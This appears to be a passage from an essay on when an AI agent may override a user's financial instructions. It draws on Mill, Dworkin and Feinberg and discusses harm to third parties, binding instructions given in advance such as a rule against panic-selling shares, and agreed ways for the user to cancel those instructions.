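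Harm to others is a separate possible reason to override a request. Dworkin, in *Paternalism* (1972), pointed out that Mill's "one simple principle" is really two: preventing harm to others can justify force, and a person's own good never can. If the user wants to cancel the liability cover on her car, people she injures could go without compensation. An agent that refuses for their sake is not being paternalistic, though the refusal may still be wrong for other reasons. Sunstein (2025), in *Brave New World*, suggests that choice engines might nudge people to take account of costs to others, or even require it. Her deductible gives the agent no such reason to intervene, unless someone else in her household will have to help pay it.

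### Instructions given in advance

A user can also give her agent permission in advance to refuse her later instructions. She might tell it not to sell her shares within a week of a market crash, however much she begs. Thaler and Sunstein describe a similar arrangement for pensions, Save More Tomorrow, in which workers agree now to save part of their future pay rises. Workers find this easier than saving from their current pay because it doesn't feel like a loss.

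Feinberg's view supports such arrangements, because he thought people have authority over their own futures and may bind themselves. The agent that holds on to her shares in March is therefore carrying out her decision. Predicting that she will regret a choice doesn't give the agent the same authority. In Arneson's example, young people choose to smoke although they know older smokers often wish they had never started. On Feinberg's view, nobody may stop them on behalf of their older selves. Similarly, the agent may not refuse the $500 deductible on the grounds that she will regret the expense when she retires. It may refuse if she has told it to reject any insurance that costs more than three times its average payout.

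Advance instructions cause trouble when the user's circumstances change in ways she didn't foresee. If she needs to sell her shares to pay for an operation, a rule she made to protect herself from panic shouldn't stop her. She and the agent can prevent this by agreeing at the start on how she can cancel the rule, for example by repeating her request after 48 hours or by giving a reason she listed as an exception.

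An agent can use the same approach to decide which instruction to follow for Ana, who chose a certain million and then asked to exchange it for the gamble. If she told the agent in advance to ignore that request, it should keep to her plan unless she cancels it in the way they agreed. If she only chose the million, she kept her right to change her mind. The agent should then remind her why she chose the million, tell her what the exchange will cost, and make the exchange if she still wants it.
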